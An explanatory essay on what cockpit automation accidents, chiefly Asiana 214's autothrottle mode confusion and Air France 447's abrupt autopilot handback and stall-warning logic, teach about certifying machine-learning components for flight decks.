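# Design lessons from cockpit automation accidents for machine-learning automation

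## How airliner automation works and what changes when it is learned

Airliner automation is the computers, sensors and motors that fly a passenger aircraft, or help its pilots fly it, without their continuous input. By the mid-1970s, the average airliner had more than 100 cockpit instruments and controls, according to *Safety behaviours* (2019), a training booklet from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA). Designers responded with screens that merged several instruments into one, and with systems that took over more of the pilots' work. Crews still made errors, including some new ones that arose from the automation. Investigators have documented the resulting accidents in unusual detail, and their findings now matter to engineers who want to bring learned automation to the cockpit. Engineers fit the behaviour of learned automation to data or find it by training, instead of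 writing it out as rules.

### An ordinary flight

When an airliner's pilot pulls back on the controls at take-off speed, the nose rises and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, increases. A larger angle gives more lift, up to a critical value of around 15 degrees on many wings. Beyond that, the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface, lift falls and drag rises sharply. This is a stall, and it has nothing to do with the engines stopping. A pilot cannot recognise a stall from the position of the nose alone. An aircraft with its nose 10 degrees above the horizon, sinking along a path 20 degrees below it, has an angle of attack of roughly 30 degrees and is deeply stalled, although its attitude looks like a climb. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. A wing needs a larger angle of attack to carry the same weight at a lower speed, so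 crews routinely avoid stalls by keeping their airspeed high enough.

As the aircraft accelerates and the flaps retract, the forces on it change and the nose tends to drift up or down. Pitch trim corrects this so that the pilot does not have to keep constant pressure on the controls. On most airliners it tilts the whole horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, until the aircraft holds its attitude unaided. The pilot's ordinary pitch control, the elevator, is a smaller surface hinged to the back of the stabiliser, so a badly wrong trim setting can overpower it.

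The flight director calculates the pitch and bank needed to reach a chosen height or heading and shows the pilot how to steer, using a pair of bars or a similar symbol on the main display. It does not move the control surfaces, so during the climb the pilot steers towards the symbol. The autopilot uses the same kind of guidance but moves the control surfaces itself. Crews commonly engage the autopilot within minutes of take-off and leave it on until shortly before landing. A separate function, the autothrottle, adjusts engine thrust.

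The autopilot and autothrottle each work in modes, which determine the targets they follow and the controls they move. In a typical climb, the thrust stays fixed and the autopilot holds the airspeed by raising or lowering the nose. When the aircraft levels off, the autopilot uses the nose to hold the altitude, and the autothrottle takes over the airspeed. The speed display may show the same number before and after, even though a different device now controls the airspeed. In some descent modes, neither device adds power as the airspeed falls, which the crew of Asiana 214 did not expect before it crashed in 2013.

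Many recent airliners also have envelope protection, software that stops the aircraft from exceeding limits such as stall angle or maximum speed. If the pilot of an Airbus A320 pulls the sidestick fully back in normal conditions, the computers raise the nose only as far as a safe angle of attack. Boeing's 777 makes the controls heavier near the limit, but the pilot can still push past it. Both systems depend on measurements of airspeed and angle of attack, and some of the protection may stop working when those measurements disagree.

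### What the two pilots do

Airline crews divide the work between a pilot flying and a pilot monitoring, and the captain and first officer usually swap these roles from one flight to the next. With the autopilot engaged, the pilot flying is still responsible for the aircraft's path but controls it by dialling in an altitude, heading or speed, or by changing the route in the flight computer. A strip of text at the top of the display shows which modes are active. A careful pilot reads it after every change, because pressing a button requests a mode but doesn't confirm that it is active. The pilot monitoring handles the radio and checklists, moves the flaps and landing gear on request, and checks that the aircraft's speed, path and thrust are what they should be. The pilot monitoring also speaks up if something is wrong and takes control if necessary.

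On a quiet flight, then, both pilots are mostly monitoring the automation. CASA calls people "notoriously unreliable" at monitoring systems and notes that many automated systems require them to do it. Adding more automation did not solve this problem, because each system designers added to prevent pilot error was another that pilots had to monitor for malfunctions.

### How certification rates a failure

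Before an authority approves an airliner, the manufacturer has to do a functional hazard assessment, working out how each function could fail and how bad the result would be. The American version of the severity scale appears in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to meet the agency's rules on aircraft systems. The scale also has a fifth class, below the four in the table, for failures with no effect on safety.

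| Class | Effect on aircraft and occupants | Effect on the crew | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Slightly more work | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Significantly more work | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Too much strain or work to rely on accurate performance | About 1 in 10 million |
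| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacity | About 1 in 1 billion |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million flight hours. In that fleet, a failure condition at the limit for "major" would occur about 900 times, and one at the limit for "catastrophic" would have about a 9 percent chance of occurring at all. The FAA uses such figures to aid engineering judgment but does not accept them as sufficient proof.

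The rating largely determines how much redundancy a function gets. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours. If the consequence is major, a single sensor can meet the target. If it is hazardous, the same sensor fails a hundred times too often. For catastrophic consequences, the FAA also requires designers to assume that any single component will fail, however unlikely that is, and to ensure that its failure would not be catastrophic. So they add a second sensor and compare the two, or a third so that the odd one out can be rejected. If two such sensors fail independently, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 1 in 100,000 multiplied by itself, or 1 in 10 billion.

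That multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. The FAA counts multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Ice that blocks three airspeed probes at once is a common-cause failure, and three probes are then little better than one.

In the crew column, the same malfunction is minor if pilots handle it easily and hazardous if it overloads them. The class therefore depends partly on a forecast of how pilots will behave, made years before any airline pilot meets the fault. An optimistic forecast lowers the class, which permits a simpler design with less backup. The 737 MAX crashes called this reasoning into question.

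Software is hard to fit into this scheme because it does not wear out. Any mistake in it is present from the first flight, and a second computer running the same program will repeat it. Authorities therefore examine how the developer built the software. They assign it a development assurance level based on the most severe failure its errors could contribute to: A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) or E (no effect). Higher levels require more evidence from the developer.

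### Written rules and learned ones

For conventional flight software, most of that evidence is a record linking requirements, code and tests. Engineers write a requirement, for instance that the control column must shake when the angle of attack passes 14 degrees with the flaps retracted. A programmer implements it as a comparison between two numbers. Reviewers trace the line of code back to the requirement, and testers check what happens at 13.9 and 14.1 degrees. Developers must explain or remove any code that serves no requirement. Large programs can still surprise the people who wrote them, and they surprise pilots far more often, but an investigator can afterwards find the rule that caused the behavior.

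Now suppose the task is to spot other aircraft in images from a forward-facing camera. Nobody can write down in terms of pixels what a distant aeroplane looks like against every kind of sky. Engineers instead collect many images, label those that contain aircraft, and choose a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure repeatedly measures how far the function's answers are from the labels and changes the weights to reduce the difference. This method is called supervised learning. The engineers specify the task, the examples and the measure of error, but training produces the rule for telling an aeroplane from a smudge.

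*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from Airbus, Thales, Safran and other organisations, describes two differences between learned components and classical software. A learned component's behaviour depends essentially on data rather than instructions. Learning also involves chance, whereas classical methods are essentially deterministic. Chance enters mainly during training, when two runs on the same images may produce different weights. The paper covers only systems that finish learning before they enter service. Their weights stay fixed in flight, so the same image normally produces the same answer.

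They also separate three sources of error. The chosen type of function may be unable to represent the true relationship, however well engineers tune it. The training procedure may settle on weights that are good but not the best available. Generalisation error, the one of most concern for flight, arises because the training data are only a sample of what the system will meet. Testing on fresh images of the same kind gives a fair estimate of performance on such images, but much less assurance about images of low sun over snow if the collected data included none. The network will still produce an answer for such an image, because its arithmetic works on any set of pixels, and nothing in the calculation itself marks the input as unfamiliar. Adding more networks is a weak defence, since two networks trained on the same images may well fail on the same scene.

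An inspector can open the file and read a network's weights, but could not trace any of them to a requirement, as a reviewer could with the 14-degree line. Each weight is a number by which the network multiplies an intermediate result before adding it to many others, and a large network does this millions of times for each image. No single weight stands for "wing" or "cloud", and quite different sets of weights can behave almost identically on the test images. Some models learned from data are easier to inspect. Delseny and colleagues rate simple linear models as easy to interpret, though poor at complex tasks. But the tasks for which engineers most want learning, such as vision, need large networks.

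The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed the problem in a March 2024 concept paper with what it calls learning assurance, which shifts the evidence from the code to the data and the training. Applicants have to show that the data are correct and representative of the intended operation, and that the trained model performs well enough on new data. EASA said it would at first accept no supervised-learning component at levels A or B, and would accept unsupervised learning, in which the examples carry no labels, only at level D. It also ruled out using the surrounding design to justify lowering a learned component's level.

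### Learned functions on flight decks in late 2026

EASA's paper sorts applications by how much authority the person keeps. At Level 1, the system assists the pilot, who still decides and acts. It may improve what the pilot perceives (1A) or help the pilot choose a decision or action (1B). At Level 2, human-AI teaming, the system can select and carry out actions while the pilot oversees everything and can override it at any time. EASA divides this level into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). At Level 3, advanced automation, the system has full authority to decide and act, either with a person safeguarding it remotely (3A) or with no human supervision (3B). In a paper for a regulators' conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) also listed a Level 0, for automated information-gathering and analysis with no link to decisions.

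PilotEye, the machine-learning cockpit product that has gone furthest towards certification, is at the lowest level of EASA's scheme. Made by the Swiss company Daedalean and the American manufacturer Avidyne, it uses a neural network to find other aircraft and obstacles in camera images, as an aid to pilots of light aircraft. Aerospace Testing International reported that it can detect a small Cessna at two miles and a light drone at a few hundred yards, and described a plan to connect it to an autopilot for collision avoidance. That connection would move it from Level 1 to Level 2, even if the network stayed the same, because the system would steer around hazards under the pilot's oversight instead of only showing them to the pilot.

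Approval has taken longer than the system's makers hoped. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, gave early 2025 as the expected date. By June, the American and European authorities had finished two of four audits, and the company expected certification by the end of 2025, according to AIN's *situational intelligence certifiable ai empowering pilots* (2025). The company was seeking certification at level C, the highest level that EASA's 2024 paper allowed for supervised learning. In October 2025, AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI technology for civil aviation.

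Many other projects are under way, but they are not very advanced. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) reports that more than a dozen companies are working on AI-related cockpit products, some of which are already on sale for general aviation. One of them, Merlin, offers a virtual safety pilot and aims to develop autonomous flight later. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, a competition finalist at an EASA event in September, which organises information and compares options for the crew. Its developer says that the pilot remains the decision-maker. For airliners, Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* describes the first uses Airbus has in mind for its May 2026 agreement with the French AI company Mistral. Apart from Merlin's longer-term plan, these projects mostly affect the information and options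 pilots consider, and leave the controls to the pilots and the conventional autopilot.

The rules are still in draft. EASA published its first formal proposal in November 2025, for systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and Ryan reported that a second would adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA has been applying its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a design that the existing rules do not adequately cover. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published another draft of its concept paper, which covers Level 3 for the first time, along with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In this draft, EASA envisages operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

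## Asiana 214 and confusion about automation modes

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flying from Seoul as Asiana Airlines flight 214 hit the seawall just short of a runway in San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The weather was clear and the aircraft had no mechanical fault, but its speed had dropped more than 30 knots below the target. The pilots believed the autothrottle was maintaining the target speed, but it was in a mode called HOLD, which leaves the thrust levers where they are. This mismatch between what the crew believes the automation is doing and what it is actually doing is called mode confusion.

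The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the approach almost second by second, and *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* (Albright, 2020) reprints much of its account.

### A high approach

*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that the pilot flying was a captain with 9,684 flight hours, only 33.5 of them on the 777. The pilot monitoring was on his first flight as an instructor, and a relief first officer sat behind them as an observer. The runway's glideslope, a radio beam that marks the correct descent path, was out of service. The pilot flying had never made a visual approach without a glideslope in a real 777, and he told investigators that he found the prospect stressful.

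The aircraft joined the final approach about 14 nautical miles out, close to the correct three-degree path. A controller then told the crew to slow to 180 knots and keep that speed until 5 miles from the airport. The autopilot was in flight level change, a mode that controls airspeed by raising or lowering the nose. When the pilot dialled in a lower speed, the nose came up and the descent slowed from about 900 feet per minute to 300. He switched to another mode and selected a descent of 1,000 feet per minute, which was still too shallow. By 8.5 miles out, the aircraft was about 900 feet too high. He steepened the descent, but eased it again half a minute later, when the aircraft was still several hundred feet too high.

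Five miles from the runway, the aircraft was 400 feet above the correct approach path and flying at 174 knots. Test pilots from Boeing and the FAA later tried the rest of the approach in a simulator. From that height, they could not settle the aircraft on a steady approach by 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's limits on descent rate. When they started at the same speed but on the correct path, they succeeded consistently.

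### How the autothrottle entered HOLD

The pilot flying set 3,000 feet in the altitude selector in case he had to abandon the landing and climb away. Less than a minute later, he selected flight level change again. According to AeroSafety World, NTSB investigator William Bramble said that the pilot expected this to reduce thrust and steepen the descent, and had apparently forgotten the new altitude setting. Flight level change takes the aircraft to the selected altitude, which was about 1,450 feet above it, so the autopilot raised the nose and the autothrottle pushed the thrust levers forward to climb.

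The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and lowered the nose. This stopped the climb, but because the autopilot had been in flight level change mode, overriding the levers also put the autothrottle into HOLD. HOLD appeared at the top of both pilots' main displays, with a green box around it for ten seconds, but nobody noticed. The instructor was busy with the flaps, and the pilot flying had not announced the switch to flight level change, although Asiana's procedures required it.

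A few seconds later, the crew nearly restored automatic speed control by accident. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of turning both flight directors off for a visual approach and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. With the autopilot disconnected, having both off at once returns the autothrottle to its speed mode. The instructor turned off only the other pilot's flight director and left his own on. If both had been off at once, the autothrottle would have maintained 137 knots, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the accident, states that Boeing's operations and training manuals did not mention this use of the switches.

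| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 1,550 | 172 | Pilot flying selects flight level change |
| 81 | 1,500 | 169 | He disconnects the autopilot; four seconds later the levers reach idle and HOLD begins |
| 72 | 1,300 | 165 | He sets the target speed to 137 knots |
| 35 | 500 | 137 | Speed is on target and the aircraft is only slightly high |
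| 26 | 331 | 130 | Aircraft sinks slightly below the path |
| 19 | 219 | 122 | All four approach lights beside the runway show red, meaning far too low |
| 11 | 124 | 114 | Low-speed alert sounds |
| 7 | 90 | 110 | Instructor pushes the levers forward |
| 3 | 39 | 103 | Speed reaches its lowest point, with the stall warning active |

At 500 feet, the aircraft was momentarily at the correct speed and on the correct path, but it was slowing down and about to drop below the path. It was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700, and its engines were idling. Asiana's rules called for the crew to abandon the landing. The NTSB noted that crews continue about 97 percent of such unstable approaches.

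The pilot flying was afraid he would fail his training flight if all four lights turned red, so he raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft further. He had not trimmed the aircraft since disconnecting the autopilot and was already pulling on the control column with 15 or 20 pounds of force. Bramble said this made it harder to notice the extra force needed as the aircraft slowed. Bramble estimated that the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low airspeed and that the pilot flying took at least 24. Both thought the autothrottle was controlling the speed, so they had less reason to check the airspeed.

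The low-speed alert sounded regardless of what the crew believed, but its designers had intended it for cruise, when an aircraft has enough height to recover. Simulator tests suggested that the aircraft would probably have avoided the ground if the crew had begun a go-around when the alert sounded. The NTSB concluded that an alert for the approach might also need to account for height and how long the engines take to produce thrust.

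### Why the autothrottle did not wake up

The 777's autothrottle can be off but armed, meaning it is not controlling thrust but the aircraft's computers can engage it. Cox, an NTSB investigator on the case, explains the feature that engages it, known as wake-up, in *Automation exceptions and flight path management*. If the airspeed stays below a minimum for one second, the autothrottle engages and adds thrust. With landing flaps, the minimum is 8 knots below the reference landing speed, or 124 knots for flight 214.

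Wake-up engages an autothrottle that is off. In HOLD, the autothrottle is still engaged, although its motors have no power, so wake-up does nothing. So a pilot could have more protection with the autothrottle off than with it apparently on. However, switching it off would not have restored wake-up in every mode. *777 FLCH getting stall protection* (punkalouver, 2019), a post on a pilots' forum, quotes manual text for older 777s, according to which wake-up was also unavailable whenever flight level change was active. On flight 214, that mode stayed active through the instructor's flight director.

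According to the recorded speeds, flight 214 was below 124 knots about 20 seconds before impact. If wake-up had been available, it would have started adding thrust around 9 seconds before the alert sounded, probably early enough to keep the aircraft from hitting the seawall.

Boeing designed HOLD to let pilots adjust thrust briefly by moving the levers. On older models, as Cox explains, they had to disengage the autothrottle to do this. At an NTSB hearing covered by Lincoln Daily News, the retired Boeing test pilot John Cashman connected the design to the company's policy of not overriding pilots: "We try to let him be the decider."

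### What instructors knew and what regulators had said

The pilot flying told investigators that the autothrottle always maintained the selected speed while it was on, and resumed doing so when a pilot let go of the levers. He also thought it would apply go-around thrust at minimum speed, as a similar function does on the Airbus A320 he had flown before. He said he was not confident in his understanding of the system.

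Some of his instructors shared the misunderstanding. Investigators described nearly the same sequence of actions to four Asiana training captains, and only two correctly predicted that the autothrottle would stay in HOLD. A contract instructor who had taught Asiana's pilots in the 777 simulator since 2006 did not learn that HOLD offered no low-speed protection until 2012, when Boeing updated the manual. The airline's chief 777 pilot knew about the exception and assumed his pilots did too. He said it was in Boeing's manual but not in Asiana's training curriculum.

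The simulator training may have made things worse, because it demonstrated wake-up without showing when it would not work. According to Informa Markets, the pilot flying was "astonished" that the aircraft could do this. One ground instructor had run into the exception several times in flight and warned his students, including this pilot. He called the exception an anomaly, and his warning never reached the airline's manuals or Boeing.

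The problem was not limited to Asiana. In 2010, an FAA test pilot with 500 hours on the 777 was alarmed when the autothrottle of a Boeing 787, which uses essentially the same logic, let the speed fall in HOLD. He raised it with the officials certifying the aircraft. In 2011, EASA called the missing wake-up an "inconsistency", warned that such inconsistencies had contributed to accidents before, and suggested a change. Boeing replied that the autothrottle had already been certified and had caused no problems in service. It kept the design and added a clearer warning to the 787's manual that the autothrottle "will not wake up even during large deviations from target speed". The 777's manual had a shorter version of the warning.

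### How the NTSB assigned responsibility

The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* gives the probable cause in four parts, all of them about the crew. They mismanaged the descent, the pilot flying unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, they did not monitor the airspeed adequately, and they were slow to abandon the landing. The board then listed five contributing factors:

- The autothrottle and autopilot were complex, and Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described them inadequately.
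- The crew did not follow standard communication and coordination when using these systems.
- The pilot flying had too little training in visual approaches.
- The instructor supervised him inadequately.
- The crew were tired.

Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed, but argued that the autothrottle should have maintained it in HOLD mode, KQED reported. Boeing strongly disputed the NTSB's finding about complexity, according to AirlineRatings' *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings*.

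The crew could have saved the aircraft without understanding HOLD. By Cox's count, the instructor added thrust 28 seconds after the speed first dropped below target, and anyone who looked at the airspeed could have added it sooner. But the misunderstanding helps explain why they did not look, and since experienced instructors and a test pilot shared it, replacing this crew with a better one would not have removed the hazard. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the FAA to require better 777 training and to review how the aircraft controls airspeed so that manufacturers could make such systems more intuitive.

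Boeing appears to have changed the design on later aircraft. The manual text that punkalouver quotes for newer 777s describes an autothrottle that leaves HOLD when airspeed gets too low and adds more thrust the further the speed falls.

### Why pilots lose track of modes

David Woods and Nadine Sarter had spent years studying this kind of accident before flight 214. They surveyed pilots, collected incident reports and watched crews fly complete simulated flights. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) summarizes the results. In the simulator, they saw various problems, which they traced to the design of the automation and to training. The same problems occurred occasionally in airline service, usually without harm, but in a few cases they contributed to accidents. The ground instructor's repeated encounters with HOLD fit this pattern, as does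 the 787 test flight.

They also found that crews rarely noticed a mismatch from the displays. Most noticed only when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying through an altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then there might be little time to recover. According to Woods and Sarter, the risk is greatest when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without being instructed immediately beforehand, users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

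Flight 214 met all three conditions. The change to HOLD was a side effect of moving the levers, the pilot did not know what HOLD meant, and the main sign of the change was one small word on the display. Albright doubts that the word was as conspicuous as investigators tend to assume, because it competed with much else on the display. He adds that the 777's levers move when the autothrottle adjusts thrust, so a pilot with a hand on them would have felt that they were at idle.

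Training alone may not close the gaps. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60 percent of pilots said they did not feel comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown the aircraft in service for about three months. They estimated that 42 percent of their learning about it came from that flying rather than from the classroom.

### Finding the mismatch before the flight

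A designer could have found this trap on paper by drawing two state machines, one for the autothrottle and one for the pilot's idea of it. A state machine lists a system's states and the events that move it from one to another.

Three of the autothrottle's states matter here. In SPEED, it moves the levers to maintain the target speed. In THRUST, it moves them to reach the selected altitude, while the autopilot controls the speed by pitching the nose up or down. In HOLD, it does not move them. The pilot's statements suggest that he pictured a simpler autothrottle with two states: WORKING, in which it controls the speed, and OVERRIDDEN, which lasts only while he holds the levers.

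| Event | Autothrottle | Pilot's model | Do the levers behave as he expects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft descends at a selected rate | SPEED | WORKING | Yes |
| Pilot selects flight level change with 3,000 feet set | THRUST | WORKING | No, they move forward |
| Pilot pulls the levers to idle | HOLD | OVERRIDDEN | Yes |
| Pilot lets go of the levers | HOLD | WORKING | Yes, they stay at idle |
| Speed falls below 137 knots | HOLD | WORKING | No, they still stay at idle |

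The dangerous mismatch began when the pilot let go of the levers. In his mental model, this returned the autothrottle to WORKING, but the autothrottle stayed in HOLD. He could not tell the difference from the levers at first, because a working autothrottle would also have kept them at idle while the aircraft slowed from 165 knots to 137. The aircraft did what he expected for about 40 seconds, whereas his earlier mistake about the altitude setting had become apparent within three.

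An analyst can search for such mismatches systematically by starting both machines in their first states, applying every possible event and recording each new pair of states until no more appear. For each pair, the analyst checks whether the automation will correct a speed that falls below target. It will do so in THRUST with the autopilot on, by lowering the nose, but not in HOLD with the autopilot off, although in the pilot's model it would.

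With so few states, this takes a few minutes by hand. Real autoflight systems have far more combinations, so analysts use model checking, in which a program explores all of them and reports a sequence of events leading to any mismatch. Alternatively, theorem proving uses logical deduction to show that no mismatch can occur. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) contrasts formal analysis with simulation, which tests only the scenarios someone chose to run.

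They also point out that people are considerably harder to model than machines. The search depends on an accurate model of the pilot. If the analyst assumes that pilots understand HOLD, as Asiana's chief pilot did, the two machines match and the search finds nothing. An analyst who built the pilot's machine from Asiana's training slides, which left out the exception, would have found the problem.

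### Modes that nobody listed

Boeing's engineers listed the autothrottle's modes, and the software keeps track of which one is active. Suppose that engineers train a neural network to fly the approach, using airspeed, height and distance from the correct path to set pitch and thrust. The network has no list of modes, but it may still behave as though it had some. When the aircraft is high and fast, it might keep the engines at idle regardless of small changes in airspeed, and at other times adjust thrust to every change. A pilot who had seen only the second behaviour could make the same mistake as the pilot of flight 214, but without a mode name on the display as a warning.

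One way to define a mode in such a controller is as a set of situations in which it reacts to the same disturbances in the same way. Engineers can test this by pausing a simulated flight at many points, lowering the airspeed by 10 knots and checking whether the thrust rises. Networks with memory need more tests, because they carry internal values from one moment to the next and may respond differently to identical instrument readings.

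Engineers can also try to recover a state machine from a network with memory, which is called automaton extraction. They record the network's internal values over many simulated flights, group similar values together, treat each group as a state and note which states follow which. They then check how well the resulting machine predicts the network's behaviour on new flights. If its predictions are accurate, they can use a model checker to compare it with a state machine that represents what pilots have learned.

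The grouping is difficult to get right. If engineers grouped moments only by lever position, they would put HOLD and SPEED together for the 40 seconds in which both kept flight 214's engines at idle. A finer grouping might separate them but produce hundreds of states, far more than a pilot could learn. A proof about the extracted machine applies to the network only where the two behave alike, and sampled flights cannot show that they do in every situation. Engineers also have to repeat the work if they retrain the network.

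Designers could avoid some of this by keeping the modes outside the network. Conventional software would choose a mode from a short written list, display it and give the network its target. Designers could then check the list against pilots' expectations, as they could for the 777. They would still need the disturbance tests, since a network given a target of 137 knots might fail to hold it in conditions its training did not cover.

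## Air France 447 and the sudden return of control to the crew

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. Shortly after two in the morning, it was in cloud at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice blocked its airspeed probes and the autopilot switched itself off with a loud alarm. The crew knew at once that they were flying by hand, but they did not know why. Their situation differed from that of the pilots of Asiana flight 214 four years later, who thought that the automation was controlling their speed when it was not. Flight 447 hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

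Engineers call the return of control from automation to a person a handback, and the one on Air France 447 was about as abrupt as a handback can be. The *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, France's civil aviation accident authority, reconstructs it from flight recorders that searchers raised from a depth of 3,900 metres.

### Ice in all three probes

An airliner's computers calculate its airspeed from the difference between two pressures. A forward-facing tube called a pitot probe measures the pressure of the oncoming air, and other sensors measure the pressure of the undisturbed air around the aircraft. The difference grows with speed. If ice crystals collect in the tube faster than its heater can clear them, the pressure inside drops, and so does the indicated speed. These blockages usually clear by themselves within a minute or two.

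The A330 has three pitot probes feeding three separate computers, but ice caused a common-cause failure by affecting all three probes within a few seconds. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

The autopilot disconnected first. The autothrust disconnected a few seconds later and left the engines at their current thrust, which was too low for level flight because the crew had just slowed down for turbulence. The flight control computers also changed their control law, the set of rules that turns a pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. The A330's normal law protects against a stall, as the A320's does, but the computers switch to an alternate law if the airspeed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in one second. The version of alternate law that took over on flight 447 had no stall protection.

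The new law affected pitch and roll differently. In pitch, the aircraft still tended to hold its path when the pilot left the stick alone. In roll, the stick now moved the control surfaces on the wings directly, so the pilot had to correct any tendency to bank. He therefore had to work to keep the wings level while making almost no pitch inputs, using the same stick for both.

### From level flight to a stall

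The captain had left the cockpit for a scheduled rest eight minutes earlier. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft. The pilot monitoring was 37 and had 4,479. The captain had implicitly left the less experienced man as his deputy. That pilot was anxious about the storm zone ahead and had suggested several times that they climb out of the cloud.

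As the autopilot disconnected, a gust rolled the aircraft to the right. The pilot flying said "I have the controls", moved the stick to the left and pulled it back. In ten seconds, he raised the nose to 11 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft was soon climbing at about 6,000 feet per minute. At that altitude, the engines have little spare power, so an aircraft can climb this fast only by losing speed.

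The BEA found several plausible reasons for the first pull. The altitude calculation includes a correction that depends on speed, so when the probes iced over, the pilot's display showed a loss of about 330 feet that had not happened. He may have been trying to regain it. Startle, a brief involuntary reaction, could explain why he pulled so hard. Neither explains why he kept the nose up, for which the investigators could offer only possible reasons, such as his concentration on the roll and his earlier wish to climb.

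Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the pilot monitoring said "we've lost the speeds". He read out fault messages, then noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. Forty-six seconds after the disconnection, at about 37,500 feet, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying selected full thrust and pulled back again.

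The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. The automatic pitch trim was still working, and over about a minute it moved the stabiliser from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed. When the captain returned, 97 seconds after the disconnection, the angle of attack was about to pass 40 degrees and the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet per minute. His colleagues told him they had lost control and "tried everything". Neither had mentioned the stall warning or the accompanying shaking.

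At impact, the nose was 16 degrees above the horizon, as it might be in a climb, but the aircraft was falling at 108 knots while moving forward at 107.

### A warning that stopped as the stall deepened

The A330's stall warning is a synthetic voice repeating "stall", followed by a chirping sound. It starts when the angle of attack passes a threshold that depends on Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. The threshold is only about 1.5 degrees above the normal cruising angle at Mach 0.8, but it is much higher, around 10 degrees, at low Mach numbers. The system therefore needs a credible speed reading to detect a dangerous angle.

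Designers had also added a rule to prevent false alarms. Angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to work, so the computers treat their readings as invalid if all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. Without a valid reading, the stall warning cannot sound. But in a deep stall, air strikes the pitot probes from far below, and the measured speed can be much lower than the real one.

Between them, the threshold and the 60-knot rule silenced the warning when the crew needed it.

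| Time after autopilot disconnection | Angle of attack | Speed measurements | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 8 seconds | Above the cruise threshold | At least one still usable | Sounds twice, for less than a second each time |
| 8 to 10 and 12 to 14 seconds | Still above the correct threshold | All three Mach numbers far too low, so the threshold jumps to about 10 degrees | Silent |
| 46 to 100 seconds | Rises from about 6 degrees to about 40 | At least one usable | Sounds continuously |
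| From 100 seconds | Above 40 degrees | All invalid | Silent |
| From about 130 seconds | Falls when the pilot lowers the nose, but never below 35 degrees | Become valid again, then invalid | Restarts and stops repeatedly |

The last two rows show the worst feature of the design. Just over two minutes after the disconnection, the pilot flying correctly pushed the stick forward. The angle of attack decreased, the measured speeds rose enough to become valid, and the stall warning returned. If he pulled the stick back again, the speeds became invalid and the warning stopped. Anyone judging his actions by the alarm would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall and raising it ended the stall.

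It is less clear how much this reversal affected the outcome. The warning restarted ten times, and the BEA found that the pilot apparently responded at least twice by pulling back. The investigators thought that by then it was probably too late to recover. The reversal may have done more harm by confusing the captain, who entered the cockpit about three seconds before the warning stopped after sounding continuously for 54 seconds. He had missed the climb, and the warning kept stopping and restarting while he tried to understand the descent.

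### What the crew could not see

The computers measured the angle of attack throughout, but the cockpit did not display it. Pilots normally see how close they are to a stall from a red and black strip on the speed scale. The strip disappeared when the flight control computers rejected the airspeed data, leaving the audible stall warning as the only unambiguous sign. It had to compete with another alarm, for leaving the selected altitude, which had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. One pilot pressed a lit caution button, perhaps to silence the altitude alarm, but the button that cancelled that alarm was the unlit one next to it.

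The stick also gave the pilots no warning of low speed. On flight 214, the pilot had to hold the control column back with increasing force as the aircraft slowed, but an A330 in alternate law with too little thrust can slow until it stalls without anyone moving the stick.

The pilot monitoring could not easily see what the pilot flying was doing. The A330's two sidesticks are on the outer sides of the cockpit, and moving one does not move the other. He could tell from the instruments that the aircraft was climbing, but could not feel that the other pilot was causing the climb. About 90 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, he took control, saying "controls to the left". The pilot flying took it back almost immediately without saying anything. The flight recorder data show that two minutes later both men were moving their sticks at once.

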